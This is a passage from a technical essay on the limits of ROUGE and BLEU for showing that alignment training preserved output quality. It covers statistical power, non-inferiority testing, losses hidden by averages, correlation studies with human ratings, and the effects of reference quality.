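for 100 prompts, the number on which Hu and colleagues measured utility. That is about 2.9 ROUGE points in either direction. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level would detect a real loss of 1 point only about 10% of the time, and would miss a loss of 3 points about half the time. Rounding makes matters slightly worse, because two scores that both appear as 0.53 can differ by almost a full point.

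The calculation assumes that researchers compare the two models prompt by prompt. Some prompts are harder than others for both models, and taking the difference on each prompt removes this shared variation. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the two sets have a correlation of 0.5, the differences also have a standard deviation of 0.15. Treating the two sets as unrelated would widen the interval from 2.9 to 4.2 points. Alignment training that rewrites most answers would probably weaken the correlation, so researchers would need more prompts to measure its effect as precisely.

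Researchers can also estimate the interval with a paired bootstrap. A program draws prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set. It then scores both models' outputs for those prompts and records the difference between the two scores. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The method is especially useful for BLEU, which is not an average of individual scores.

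The bootstrap accounts only for the choice of prompts. Resampling the outputs of one training run can't show whether a second run with a different random seed would have lost 2 points. Small samples are a further problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argued in a 2025 position paper, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, that the usual formula for error bars, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), tends to understate the uncertainty on small benchmarks.

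Medical researchers who want to show that a cheaper drug is about as good as an established one use a non-inferiority test, and the same test suits the claim that alignment training preserved quality. Before looking at the results, the researchers choose a margin $\delta$, the largest loss they would accept. The test starts from the assumption that the true loss is at least $\delta$, and the data have to overturn it. If $\bar{d}$ is the average loss on the test set (the score before training minus the score after), the model passes at the one-sided 5% level when

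$$\bar{d} + 1.645 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} < \delta$$

A small sample makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass, whereas it makes "no significant drop" easier to report in an ordinary significance test. With 100 prompts and exactly equal average scores, the left side is still about 2.5 points, so the model would fail with a margin of 1 or 2 points.

Before running the test, researchers can work out how many prompts they need. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true loss is zero, they need

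$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842) \times s}{\delta}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2.487 \times 0.15}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}390$$

prompts for a margin of 1 ROUGE point. The next table gives the results for other sizes, again with a standard deviation of 0.15.

| Prompts | 95% interval for the change (points) | Smallest margin with an 80% chance of passing (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | ±2.9 | 3.7 |
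| 500 | ±1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,390 | ±0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | ±0.4 | 0.5 |

If the training actually lowers the score by half a point, showing that the loss is below 1 point takes four times as many prompts, or about 5,560. The required number also grows with the square of the standard deviation. With no true loss, it would be about 620 if $s$ were 0.10 and about 2,470 if it were 0.20. Researchers could show how many prompts their own data require by reporting $s$, which they can calculate from the scores they already have.

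The hardest part is choosing the margin, because a ROUGE point does not correspond to a fixed amount of quality. If every lost point came from errors like the missing "not", at 5.3 points per affected output, a 1-point margin would allow a model to reverse the meaning of almost a fifth of its summaries. If the lost points came from harmless warnings at the end of short answers, a model could fail the same test even though its quality had not dropped. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the change in overlap, but it still does not measure the change in quality.

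### Losses on a minority of prompts

Average scores can also hide a severe loss that affects only some prompts. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves this for fine-tuning methods that limit a model's average loss of safety. For an average limit $\mu$ and a larger threshold $\tau$, safety can fall by more than $\tau$ on a share $\alpha$ of the prompts without breaking the limit, as long as $\alpha\tau < \mu$.

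The proof doesn't depend on what the loss measures, so it applies to ROUGE as well. If the average is allowed to fall by 2 points, a tenth of the prompts can each fall by more than 19 points while the rest stay the same. If scores on other prompts rise, whether because the model improves or merely because it moves closer to their references in style, the losses can be larger or more common.

False refusals are a realistic example of a loss that ROUGE can miss. Suppose a model is tested on 100 reasonable prompts. After safety training, it refuses five of them, using no words that match the references, and answers the others as before. Since each prompt counts equally, average ROUGE falls by about 5%, say from 40 to 38, which is within the margin of error for a test of that size.

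BLEU hardly changes. It adds up n-grams over the whole test set, and the five refusals contribute only 50 of the 9,550 output words, so the precisions fall by about half a percent. The outputs are still longer in total than the references, so there is no brevity penalty. A BLEU score of 20.0 would become 19.9, although the model now refuses one reasonable request in twenty.

Average precision and average recall can also be misleading together. In the Hugging Face forum thread, a user asked how an average F1 could be lower than both. This can happen because the program averages the F1 scores of the individual outputs instead of calculating F1 from the average precision and recall. If one output has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and another has the reverse, both averages are 0.55, but each output has an F1 of 0.18.

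Entesari and Fazlyab replace the limit on the average with a limit on the share of examples that get worse by more than a set amount. In their main experiments, they aimed to keep that share to 5%. They measure the loss by how much less probable a safe answer becomes under the model, but alignment papers could report a similar figure for overlap, such as the share of prompts on which ROUGE fell by more than 20 points. Someone would then have to read those outputs, since a large drop may come from a false refusal or a good paraphrase. This check would find refusals with little effort, but it would miss the summary with the missing "not", whose score fell by only 5 points.

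## Studies that compare overlap scores with human ratings

Meta-evaluations test how closely overlap scores track the quality of real outputs rather than constructed examples. Most correlate a metric's scores with human ratings of outputs from several models.

The square of a Pearson correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that a metric accounts for, so a metric with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9%. But raters' errors lower every metric's correlation. If the average ratings from two separate panels have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, even a perfect measure of quality would reach only √0.5, or about 0.71, against either panel. It is therefore fairest to compare a metric's correlation with those of other metrics on the same ratings.

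### Why averages agree better than single outputs

Overlap scores nearly always do better at the system level than at the segment level, and a simple model explains most of the gap. Suppose that the quality of single outputs has a variance of 1, and that the metric equals quality plus an unrelated error with a variance of 10. The correlation between metric and quality is then

$$r_{\text{segment}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 10}} \approx 0.30$$

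Now average each system's scores over 1,000 outputs. The variance of the error shrinks to 10/1,000, or 0.01. If the systems' average quality has a variance of 0.1, the correlation across systems is

$$r_{\text{system}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.01}} \approx 0.95$$

But averaging cancels only errors that vary at random from one output to the next. A system that adds a warning to every answer, or uses rarer words than the reference writers did, loses overlap on every output. If habits like these add another 0.1 to the variance between systems, the correlation drops to √(0.1/0.21), or 0.69, and scoring more outputs will barely raise it. Alignment training changes a model's habits, so a before-and-after comparison is likely to contain this kind of error.

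### Translation

BLEU should work best on translation, the task it was designed for, but researchers questioned it early even there. Scialom and Hill (2021), in *BEAMetrics*, credit a 2006 paper by Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues with showing that a gain in BLEU is neither necessary nor sufficient for a real improvement. In 2018 Ehud Reiter reviewed 284 correlations from 34 papers. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, summarize his review as finding BLEU useful for diagnosing translation systems during development, but not for other tasks or for single segments. Reiter also advised against using BLEU to test scientific hypotheses. The claim that a training method does not reduce quality is such a hypothesis, and it usually concerns tasks other than translation.

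High system-level correlations can also come from a few very bad systems, as Nitika Mathur and colleagues showed in 2020. Suppose people rate five systems at 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74 out of 100, and the systems' BLEU scores are 31, 29, 30, 29 and 31. The correlation is zero. Add a broken sixth system with a rating of 40 and a BLEU score of 15, and the correlation rises to 0.98, although BLEU still doesn't help choose among the five good systems. Mathur and colleagues proposed comparing pairs of systems instead and counting, for a given BLEU threshold, how often researchers would accept a difference that human ratings don't confirm and how often they would dismiss one that the ratings do confirm.

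Benjamin Marie showed in 2022 that a difference of half a BLEU point, which translation researchers long treated as meaningful, is often not statistically significant. In 2024, Tom Kocmi and colleagues studied how large a difference in scores must be before people notice it. For COMET-22, a learned metric, a difference of 0.0056 on a scale from 0 to 1 corresponded to 80% agreement with human judgments, which is close to the difference needed for reliable statistical significance. These two thresholds differ for BLEU, so a statistically significant change in BLEU isn't necessarily one that people would notice. Thresholds from translation also don't necessarily apply to chat replies.

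In 2021, Kocmi and colleagues used human judgments of 4,380 translation systems to compare metrics. According to Scialom and Hill, Kocmi and colleagues recommended dropping BLEU as the field's standard. WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs a competition for metrics, subtitled its 2022 results "Stop Using BLEU", on the grounds that neural metrics were better and more robust.

Part of the change came from better human ratings. WMT had relied for some years on direct assessment, in which raters give each translation a score out of 100. Gehrmann and colleagues report that these raters often ranked professional human translations below machine output. When experts marked and classified each error, they correctly ranked the human translations highest, and metrics correlated much better with the new ratings. Inaccurate human ratings may therefore explain some of the weak correlations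 in the older literature.

The 2025 competition complicates the case against BLEU. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics on about 20 systems for each of 16 language pairs. The table gives averages for the 14 pairs with professional reference translations. The system-level figure measures how well the metric and the raters agree on which of two systems is better, taking statistical certainty into account, so guessing would give about 0.5. The segment-level figure is how often the metric and the raters agreed on which of two translations of the same source text was better, or that the two were tied.

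| Metric | System level | Segment level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 as a model judge, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| chrF (overlap of character sequences) | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Control that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Control that sees only the source text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

BLEU beat COMET-22 at both levels, and chrF beat both metrics. Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the simple metrics surprising and don't fully explain it. They note that the source texts were fewer, longer and harder than in earlier years, and that the languages and translation quality varied more. The segment-level lead is less impressive than it looks, because a control model given neither the source nor the reference scored 0.494, and BLEU scored only five points higher by comparing the output with a professional translation.

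One likely reason for COMET-22's poor results is that some translation developers tune their systems to do well on particular metrics. In a further analysis of systems chosen with this problem in mind, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 at the system level, while BLEU stayed at 0.769. A learned metric seems to become less useful as a measure once developers optimize for it, and few developers now optimize for BLEU. The reward model in an alignment paper is in a similar position to COMET-22, since the training directly raises its score. This is a reasonable argument for reporting a score that the training did not target, though that score still has to measure quality.

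WMT (2026) continued the competition this year, with a focus on judging translations in context.

### Summarization

Good summaries can differ more than good translations, because they may select different facts. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared overlap scores with human ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. Four of the five came from different systems and one from a human writer. Five crowd workers rated each summary from −1 to 1. For single summaries, the Spearman correlation with overall quality ratings was 0.290 for ROUGE-1, 0.274 for ROUGE-L and 0.311 for BLEU.

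Böhm and colleagues also tested how well the metrics identify good summaries, defined as those with an average human rating of at least 0.5 that ranked among the top two for their article. Of the summaries that ROUGE-1 marked as good, 39% met this definition, and ROUGE-1 found 43% of all the summaries that met it. Summaries with the highest possible human rating had about the same average ROUGE-2 score as summaries with lower ratings. Böhm and colleagues accept earlier findings that ROUGE ranks whole systems reliably when researchers average over many documents, but they were concerned with reinforcement learning, which has to score each summary separately. When they trained systems on a reward learned from the human ratings, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from systems trained to raise ROUGE.

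In SummEval, a 2021 dataset by Alexander Fabbri and colleagues, experts rated 1,600 summaries on four scales, each for a different kind of quality. The summaries came from 16 models that each summarized the same 100 news articles. Scialom and Hill calculated Pearson correlations between overlap scores and these ratings for individual summaries, using one reference for each. They also included two simple measures that don't use the reference: the summary's length and the share of its three-word sequences that don't occur in the article.

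| Measure | Correctness | Relevance | Coherence | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.179 | 0.333 | 0.188 | 0.136 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.157 | 0.268 | 0.182 | 0.121 |
| BLEU | 0.070 | 0.208 | 0.130 | 0.069 |
| Length | 0.081 | 0.266 | 0.086 | −0.029 |
| New three-word sequences | −0.352 | −0.310 | −0.305 | −0.268 |

ROUGE does best on relevance, which is whether the summary selects the important content. This is expected, because a summary that covers the right content will share names and topic words with the reference. But the summary's word count does nearly as well as ROUGE-L. For correctness, the amount of text that a summary copies from the article is about twice as informative as ROUGE-1, presumably because most of these models made their mistakes when they departed from the article's wording. Judging correctness by the amount of copied text would underrate a model that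 paraphrases well.

The weak correlation between overlap scores and human ratings of correctness creates the greatest risk of false assurance that quality was preserved. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Joshua Maynez and colleagues, which found that similarity metrics fail to detect whether a summary adds claims that its source does not support. ROUGE would therefore be a poor way to detect whether alignment training had made a summarizer invent slightly more claims.

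### Answers to questions

In question answering, how well overlap scores match human ratings depends heavily on how much the answer can vary. *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions that require local knowledge, has some of the best results for overlap scores. On questions about text, BLEU, chrF and ROUGE-L had system-level correlations above 0.85 with human judgments of correctness. They did better than BERTScore, which compares word meanings using a neural network's internal representations. On questions about images, the correlations fell substantially for every metric except model judges.

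*BALSAM* (2025), a platform for testing Arabic language models, shows how style distorts overlap scores. In one example, the correct answer was "Paris". One model gave only that word, while others wrote 25 words or more. The extra words lower precision, so the terse model would score far higher without being more accurate. The correlations of ROUGE and BLEU with human judgments were low on average and varied widely between task categories. They generally improved when the researchers had a language model extract the answer from each output before scoring, which suggests that the surrounding words had caused part of the error.

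The same problem appears in *Beyond BLEU*, a small study of plant descriptions by Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned Llama models to answer questions in French about botanical texts, and a biodiversity expert rated 100 of the answers from 1 to 5. The correlation with the expert's accuracy ratings was about 0.22 for BLEU and 0.29 for ROUGE-L. One question was about the color of the hairs on the underside of a plant's leaflets. The reference answer was "The hairs are white." The model answered that the underside has fairly dense, semi-erect white hairs, and the expert gave it top marks for accuracy, completeness and fluency. The answer's BLEU score was 1.7 out of 100 and its ROUGE-L score was 22.2.

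Nainia and colleagues warn that high scores can hide serious errors, but their three printed examples all show the opposite, with accurate answers losing points for their wording or a minor omission. The correlations are also weaker evidence against the metrics than they seem. The average accuracy rating was 4.74 out of 5, so most answers must have had the top mark, and no metric can correlate strongly with ratings that hardly vary. The study had only one rater and 100 answers, and with that few answers the 95% confidence interval for ROUGE-L's correlation runs from about 0.10 to 0.46.

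Medical questions provide a larger sample. Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025), in *MORQA*, gathered 16,041 expert judgments of answers in English and Chinese, with reference answers by medical professionals. Practicing doctors rated the English answers about skin conditions and wounds. For the general health questions, Yim and colleagues used ratings from a 2017 competition. These are the Spearman correlations with overall quality for single answers in English:

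| Metric | Skin conditions | General health | Wound care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| A variant of BLEU | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as a model judge | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

All the metrics were compared with the same ratings, so noise in the ratings can't explain why ROUGE-1 did so much worse than the others. But even the model judge's correlations are modest, which suggests that the ratings were noisy or the answers were hard to tell apart.

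Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues concluded in 2021 that ROUGE-L is uninformative about the quality of long answers, meaning those of a paragraph or more, and is easy to game. In 2023 Fangyuan Xu and colleagues had experts in seven fields choose between pairs of long answers. No existing metric predicted the experts' choices, although some correlated with particular qualities such as coherence.

### Conversation and stories

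Acceptable responses vary even more in conversation. In 2016 Chia-Wei Liu and colleagues compared BLEU, ROUGE and other scores with human ratings of dialogue systems' replies. The scores correlated very weakly with the ratings for casual Twitter exchanges, and not at all for technical support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. Of the older studies, this one is closest to how alignment papers use BLEU on preference data, where the reference is also just one of many possible replies. Today's chat models write much longer and better replies than the systems of 2016, so the exact correlations may be different now, but there are still as many acceptable replies.

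For stories, the correlation disappears. In *OpenMEVA*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had five models write 2,000 stories, half of them about 50 words long and half up to about 250. Five people rated each story from 1 to 5 and agreed with each other reasonably well. BLEU's Pearson correlation with the ratings was −0.024 for the short stories and −0.054 for the long ones, neither significantly different from zero. UNION, a neural model trained to tell human stories from deliberately damaged ones, reached 0.412 and 0.326 without using a reference. The ratings could therefore be partly predicted, although overlap with a single human-written story did not predict them.

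### Where overlap scores hold their own

Agreement with human ratings does not decline steadily from translation to stories. Scialom and Hill combined 11 datasets of human ratings into one benchmark and found that ROUGE and METEOR (an overlap metric that also matches word stems and synonyms) often agreed with the ratings as well as the neural metrics of the time did. For seven of the datasets, the table gives Pearson correlations between each metric and human ratings of correctness when one reference was available. BLEURT is a metric trained on ratings of translations.

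| Task and dataset | ROUGE-1 | METEOR | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation (WMT 2019) | 0.160 | 0.162 | 0.155 | 0.205 | 0.228 |
| Describing data (WebNLG) | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0.536 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Image captions (Pascal50s) | 0.434 | 0.429 | 0.295 | 0.439 | 0.516 |
| News summaries (RealSumm) | 0.474 | 0.537 | 0.376 | 0.393 | 0.341 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.179 | 0.162 | 0.070 | 0.124 | 0.098 |
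| General questions (Efficient QA) | 0.355 | 0.337 | 0.108 | 0.124 | 0.226 |
| Questions about images (OK-VQA) | 0.195 | 0.057 | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.152 |

ROUGE-1 correlated better with human ratings than BLEURT did on both sets of English news summaries and both sets of questions. BLEU was usually the weakest metric or close to it, so overlap metrics should not all be judged alike. The table only partly supports Scialom and Hill's argument that metrics get worse as tasks allow more kinds of answer and require more general knowledge. Correlations are low for image questions, but they are also low for translation, the most constrained task in the table. Differences in the systems, the rating scales and the spread of quality evidently affect the coefficients as much as the task does. A correlation of 0.5 on one dataset and 0.2 on another is therefore weak evidence that the metric works better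 on the first task.

The raters' task also matters. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.474 on RealSumm but only 0.179 on SummEval, although both contain summaries of news articles. On RealSumm, raters checked which units of content from a reference summary appeared in the output. This also measures overlap, but in meaning instead of words, so agreement with ROUGE is not surprising. On SummEval, experts rated correctness on a scale.

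In the Chinese part of the medical study, Yim and colleagues similarly asked the rater to judge whether an answer was consistent with the reference. On skin conditions, ROUGE-2 had a Spearman correlation of 0.41 with these judgments, slightly above Gemini's 0.38. ROUGE-2's correlation was much lower on wound care, at 0.17, and ROUGE-L's was only 0.12 on skin conditions. Ratings of this kind can show that a metric measures agreement with a reference, but they cannot show that answers that differ from the reference are worse, which is what matters for a model whose style has changed.

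Automatic and human evaluations also agree more easily when outputs are very bad. In a 2025 competition in which language models answered questions about supplied material, the two broadly agreed. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) suggests this was because many answers had technical faults and were easy to recognize as wrong. The large drop in BLEU in the PRO experiment that omitted the supervised term fits this explanation. Overlap scores may be enough to detect a collapse in quality, even where they can't detect a modest decline.

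### Correlation with what?

Dozens of papers have reported how poorly metrics correlate with human judgments of quality, but Gehrmann and colleagues deny that such a correlation is desirable, because quality is "a vastly under-defined property". A text can be fluent but false, or complete but clumsy, and a single score cannot closely track all of these qualities when they are only weakly correlated. Gehrmann and colleagues cite Yvette Graham's analysis of summaries from a 2004 evaluation, which found almost no correlation between language quality and how well a summary covered its source. In the botanical study, the expert's fluency ratings had a correlation of only 0.35 with accuracy and 0.17 with completeness.

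Researchers also disagree about what to ask raters to judge. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a review by David Howcroft and colleagues of 165 papers on text generation. The papers used 204 names for aspects of quality, which the reviewers reduced to 71 distinct criteria. The word "fluency" covered 15 of them. The papers did not define the criterion for more than half of their 478 rating questions. A metric's correlation with ratings of "overall quality" may therefore depend more on what a particular group of raters happened to notice than on the metric.

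Gehrmann and colleagues propose using several metrics, each with a narrow and well-defined purpose, alongside human evaluation. Human evaluation is expensive. In one careful protocol for checking factual accuracy, a rater needed 20 to 30 minutes for a 300-word text, which cost about $30, but the raters found kinds of error that automatic metrics missed.

The correlation studies still have some value despite this objection. If ROUGE hardly correlates with correctness, coherence or fluency, it is a poor measure of quality under most definitions. But the objection does mean that "quality was preserved" is too vague to test. An alignment paper would have to specify which property it means, such as factual accuracy in summaries, and use a metric that researchers have compared with human ratings of that property.

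### Different systems and different versions of one system

Nearly all these studies compare different systems, and a high correlation with human ratings in that setting does not guarantee a valid comparison between two versions of one model. This is partly because correlation ignores constant shifts. Suppose a model's answers to three prompts have human ratings of 2, 3 and 4, and ROUGE scores of 20, 30 and 40. After training, the ratings are the same, but each answer ends with a warning that lowers its ROUGE score by 5 points, so the scores are 15, 25 and 35. The correlation is 1.0 both before and after training, but the average ROUGE score has fallen by 5 points with no loss of quality. A study that reports only how well ROUGE ranks outputs within each version would miss this problem.

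The choice of systems also affects how often BLEU agrees with human raters. Twenty translation systems form 190 pairs, and in many of them one system is clearly better. BLEU agreed with the WMT raters on 76.7% of pairs under ordinary pairwise accuracy, but that average includes these easy pairs. The WMT organizers also had people rate only the half of the source texts on which the systems' translations differed most, to make differences between systems easier to see.

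Metrics are less reliable when the systems being compared are close in quality, as two versions of one model are likely to be. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Manik Bhandari and colleagues, who found that summarization metrics disagree with one another whenever the range of quality is narrow, whether the summaries are all good or all bad. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports that agronomists rated the answers of several language models very highly, with no statistically significant differences between the models, while ROUGE and other automatic scores were much more mixed. The project concluded that finding finer differences would require more precise datasets and metrics.

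A better-suited study would take many models before and after alignment training, have people rate both versions on the same prompts, and correlate the change in the metric with the change in the ratings. Guan and colleagues did part of this. They sorted each set of 1,000 stories by human rating and formed 80 overlapping groups of 200 stories, from the worst to the best. They then compared every pair of groups to see whether differences in the average metric score matched differences in the average rating. Significant gains in a metric usually went with significant gains in the ratings. But when BERTScore, or a dialogue metric called RUBER-BERT, rose by an insignificant amount, the ratings could well have fallen significantly, so an insignificant change in these scores did not show that the ratings had held steady. The groups were not versions of one model, however, and this last finding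 concerns neural metrics, not BLEU.

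## Experiments that change the reference texts

The weak correlations between overlap scores and human ratings may arise because the references are poor, or because counting shared words is a poor way to compare an output with even a good reference. Researchers can separate these two causes by changing the references while keeping the outputs and the metric the same.

### BLEU with references from strong models

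The best evidence for BLEU comes from *BLEUBERI*, in which Chang and colleagues tested BLEU on the same Chatbot Arena comparisons as the rule of picking the longer answer. The 900 comparisons exclude ties. They have no reference answers, so the team had nine newer language models write some, and all nine answered 889 of the prompts. In each comparison, the reply with the higher BLEU score against the references was selected.

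With five references per prompt, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the length rule and 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. A reward model with 27 billion parameters agreed 75.6% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 77.6% according to its analysis. Either way, BLEU came within 3.5 points of models trained to predict human preferences. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 3 points, so part of BLEU's shortfall may be due to chance, but its lead over the length rule is too large to be.

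This result depended heavily on which model wrote the references. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, agreement was above 72%. With one from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, it was 60.9%, worse than choosing by length. The number of references probably mattered less, since Claude's reference alone came within about two points of the full set of five, which included it.

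A strong model doesn't always write useful references. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references gave only 69.5% agreement, which Chang and colleagues attribute to their length. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the replies, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the reference models, the gap in length between references and replies correlated with agreement at −0.78.

References that are moderately longer than the replies may help BLEU match users' preferences by favoring longer replies, regardless of content. Suppose a reference has 320 words and the two replies have 200 and 250. The brevity penalty multiplies their scores by 0.55 and 0.76, which gives the longer reply a 38% advantage before wording counts. Users also tended to prefer longer replies. BLEU did more than measure length, because neither the brevity penalty nor n-gram precision alone matched users' preferences as well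 as the full formula. But if alignment training makes a model's replies longer, that alone could raise its BLEU score against long references.

BLEU scores also partly reflected content. When one user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English, the reply with the higher BLEU shared the language labels and the figure of 6.1 billion with the reference. In a larger sample of about 18,000 comparisons, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because the same mathematical result can be written in many ways. Better references would not fix that problem, because BLEU would still be matching words.

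### BLEU as a training reward

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model generated eight answers to each prompt, and training made the answers with above-average BLEU more likely. They trained on the 5,000 prompts with the lowest initial BLEU from a pool of 50,000. Nearly half of the pool's references were written by humans, and the rest came from language models. For comparison, they trained the same models with the 8-billion-parameter reward model and, separately, by supervised fine-tuning on the references for the same number of steps. The table shows average scores out of 100 on four sets of chat prompts, judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

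| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward model | BLEU reward | Developer's own chat version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 | 40.1 |

Training on BLEU improved all three models and roughly matched training on the reward model. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B by only 1 point and lowered Qwen2.5-3B by more than 4, so the gains didn't come from the training procedure alone. When a program checked claims against web searches, the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B scored higher for factuality than the reward-model version on two sets of questions and about the same on a third.

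These results are evidence against the common belief that a model trained on BLEU will learn to match phrases at the expense of good writing. But supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the references, did about as well or better. BLEU may therefore have worked because it moved the models closer to good reference answers, which would not show that it can measure quality in answers that differ from the references.

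Two of the paper's coauthors also compared 120 pairs of outputs from Qwen2.5-7B without knowing which training method had produced each one. One rated the BLEU-trained model's output better or tied in 67.5% of pairs. The other did so in 52.5%, or 63 pairs, and preferred the output of the model trained on the reward model in the remaining 57. The two models may well be about equal, but with so few pairs the comparison could miss a moderate difference.

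The choice of references also affected training. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B reached an average of 45.3 with the original mixed references, 42.4 with Claude's, and 34.6 with Gemini's, which was almost exactly its average before training. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but the training setup cut off the model's answers at 512, so the model often could not match their length.

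BLEU also penalized a new opening phrase only slightly, because one extra word barely lowers the score of a long answer. After training, Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!", a phrase found in fewer than 1% of the references.

### New references for news summaries

One reference is a narrow standard for a summary. *References Matter* (2025) scored human summaries against other human summaries of the same text, and the average ROUGE-L was only 25 to 29 points across three datasets. In one dataset of news articles with 11 human summaries each, the highest- and lowest-scoring human summaries of an article differed by about 35 ROUGE-1 points on average. The outputs of all the tested systems differed by less than 20 points.

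The same study then ranked systems using one randomly chosen reference per text, and repeated this 100 times. Under BLEU and ROUGE, correlations between rankings from different draws were very weak to moderate, and some were negative. All systems shared the same references within a draw, so using the same references before and after alignment training would not remove this problem. Metrics that compare meaning gave more stable rankings, so the instability comes partly from word matching.

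For two of the most popular news datasets, however, the references themselves are a large part of the problem. The datasets' creators used existing text as summaries instead of commissioning new ones. CNN/DailyMail uses the bullet points that accompanied articles on the two news sites. XSum uses the opening sentence of BBC articles, and its standard version removes that sentence from the text given to the model. The reference can therefore contain facts that are missing from the model's input.

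Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had people rate these references together with summaries from ten language models and two older fine-tuned systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the XSum references scored 0.37 for faithfulness to the article. An instruction-trained version of GPT-3 scored 0.97 with no examples in its prompt and 0.77 with five XSum references as examples, so imitating the references made the model less faithful.

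On XSum, ROUGE-L tended slightly to rank less faithful systems higher. Its Kendall correlation with faithfulness across systems was −0.27, compared with 0.54 on CNN/DailyMail, where the references were more faithful. BERTScore, BARTScore and BLEURT, which all use neural networks, did little better on XSum, with correlations from −0.23 to −0.08.

Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers to summarize 50 articles from each dataset, and raters found the new summaries far better than the original references. When the team recomputed ROUGE-L on XSum with the freelancers' summaries as references, its correlation with faithfulness went from negative to clearly positive. They call this an initial study, and it covers only ROUGE-L and faithfulness.

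In *Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2023), three news experts rewrote the references for 200 articles from each dataset. The new references had to name the people or organizations involved, the date, the event and its result, whenever the article gave them. They were almost the same length as the originals. The table shows the ROUGE-L scores of the same outputs against both sets of references. GPT-3 was an instruction-trained version prompted without examples, while the other models were fine-tuned on the original references.

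| Model | XSum, original | XSum, rewritten | CNN/DailyMail, original | CNN/DailyMail, rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEGASUS | 29.30 | 17.03 | 36.86 | 33.84 |
| BART-large | 26.78 | 17.93 | 37.15 | 34.30 |
| T5-large | 24.73 | 19.46 | 37.01 | 34.34 |
| GPT-3 | 15.86 | 25.42 | 27.51 | 34.25 |

On XSum, the rewritten references exactly reversed the order of these four models. On CNN/DailyMail, they moved GPT-3 from more than 9 points behind to level with the others. In a human evaluation on 50 articles per dataset, GPT-3 beat the fine-tuned models on nearly every measure, so the large gap under the original references had wrongly suggested that it was worse. BERTScore also ranked GPT-3 last on both datasets with the original references and first with the rewritten ones. In this case, the references caused more of the error than the choice between matching words and comparing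 meaning.

Models scored higher against the original references if they had learned the references' style and omissions. Alignment training can therefore lower a model's score, because it moves the model away from imitating a dataset and toward following instructions. Researchers who used the original references to compare a model fine-tuned on XSum with an instruction-trained one could report a loss of 13 ROUGE points, even though people would judge the instruction-trained model to be better.

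On CNN/DailyMail, Zhang and colleagues found a fairly high correlation of 0.72 between ROUGE-L and relevance ratings, but ROUGE-L was still somewhat biased toward the fine-tuned systems over the large language models. Among the large language models alone, a model that scored more than 5 ROUGE-L points higher than another usually got better human ratings. Alignment papers often draw conclusions from differences of about 0.5 points.

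Model-written summaries may now be better references than the ones in older datasets. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, collected 50 recent examples for each of five summarization tasks. Annotators consistently preferred summaries by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the human references. The team also counted sentences with claims that contradicted the source or had no basis in it:

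| Task | GPT-4 | Human references |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single news article | 8 | 13 |
| Several news articles | 5 | 62 |
| English article, Chinese summary | 16 | 15 |
| Dialogue | 5 | 15 |
| Computer code | 9 | 46 |

But Pu and colleagues collected their news and dialogue references in the same way as the older datasets, so the result doesn't show that models beat careful human writers. When Zhang and colleagues compared their freelancers' summaries with those of instruction-trained GPT-3, raters liked the two about equally overall, though individual preferences differed and agreement between raters was low.

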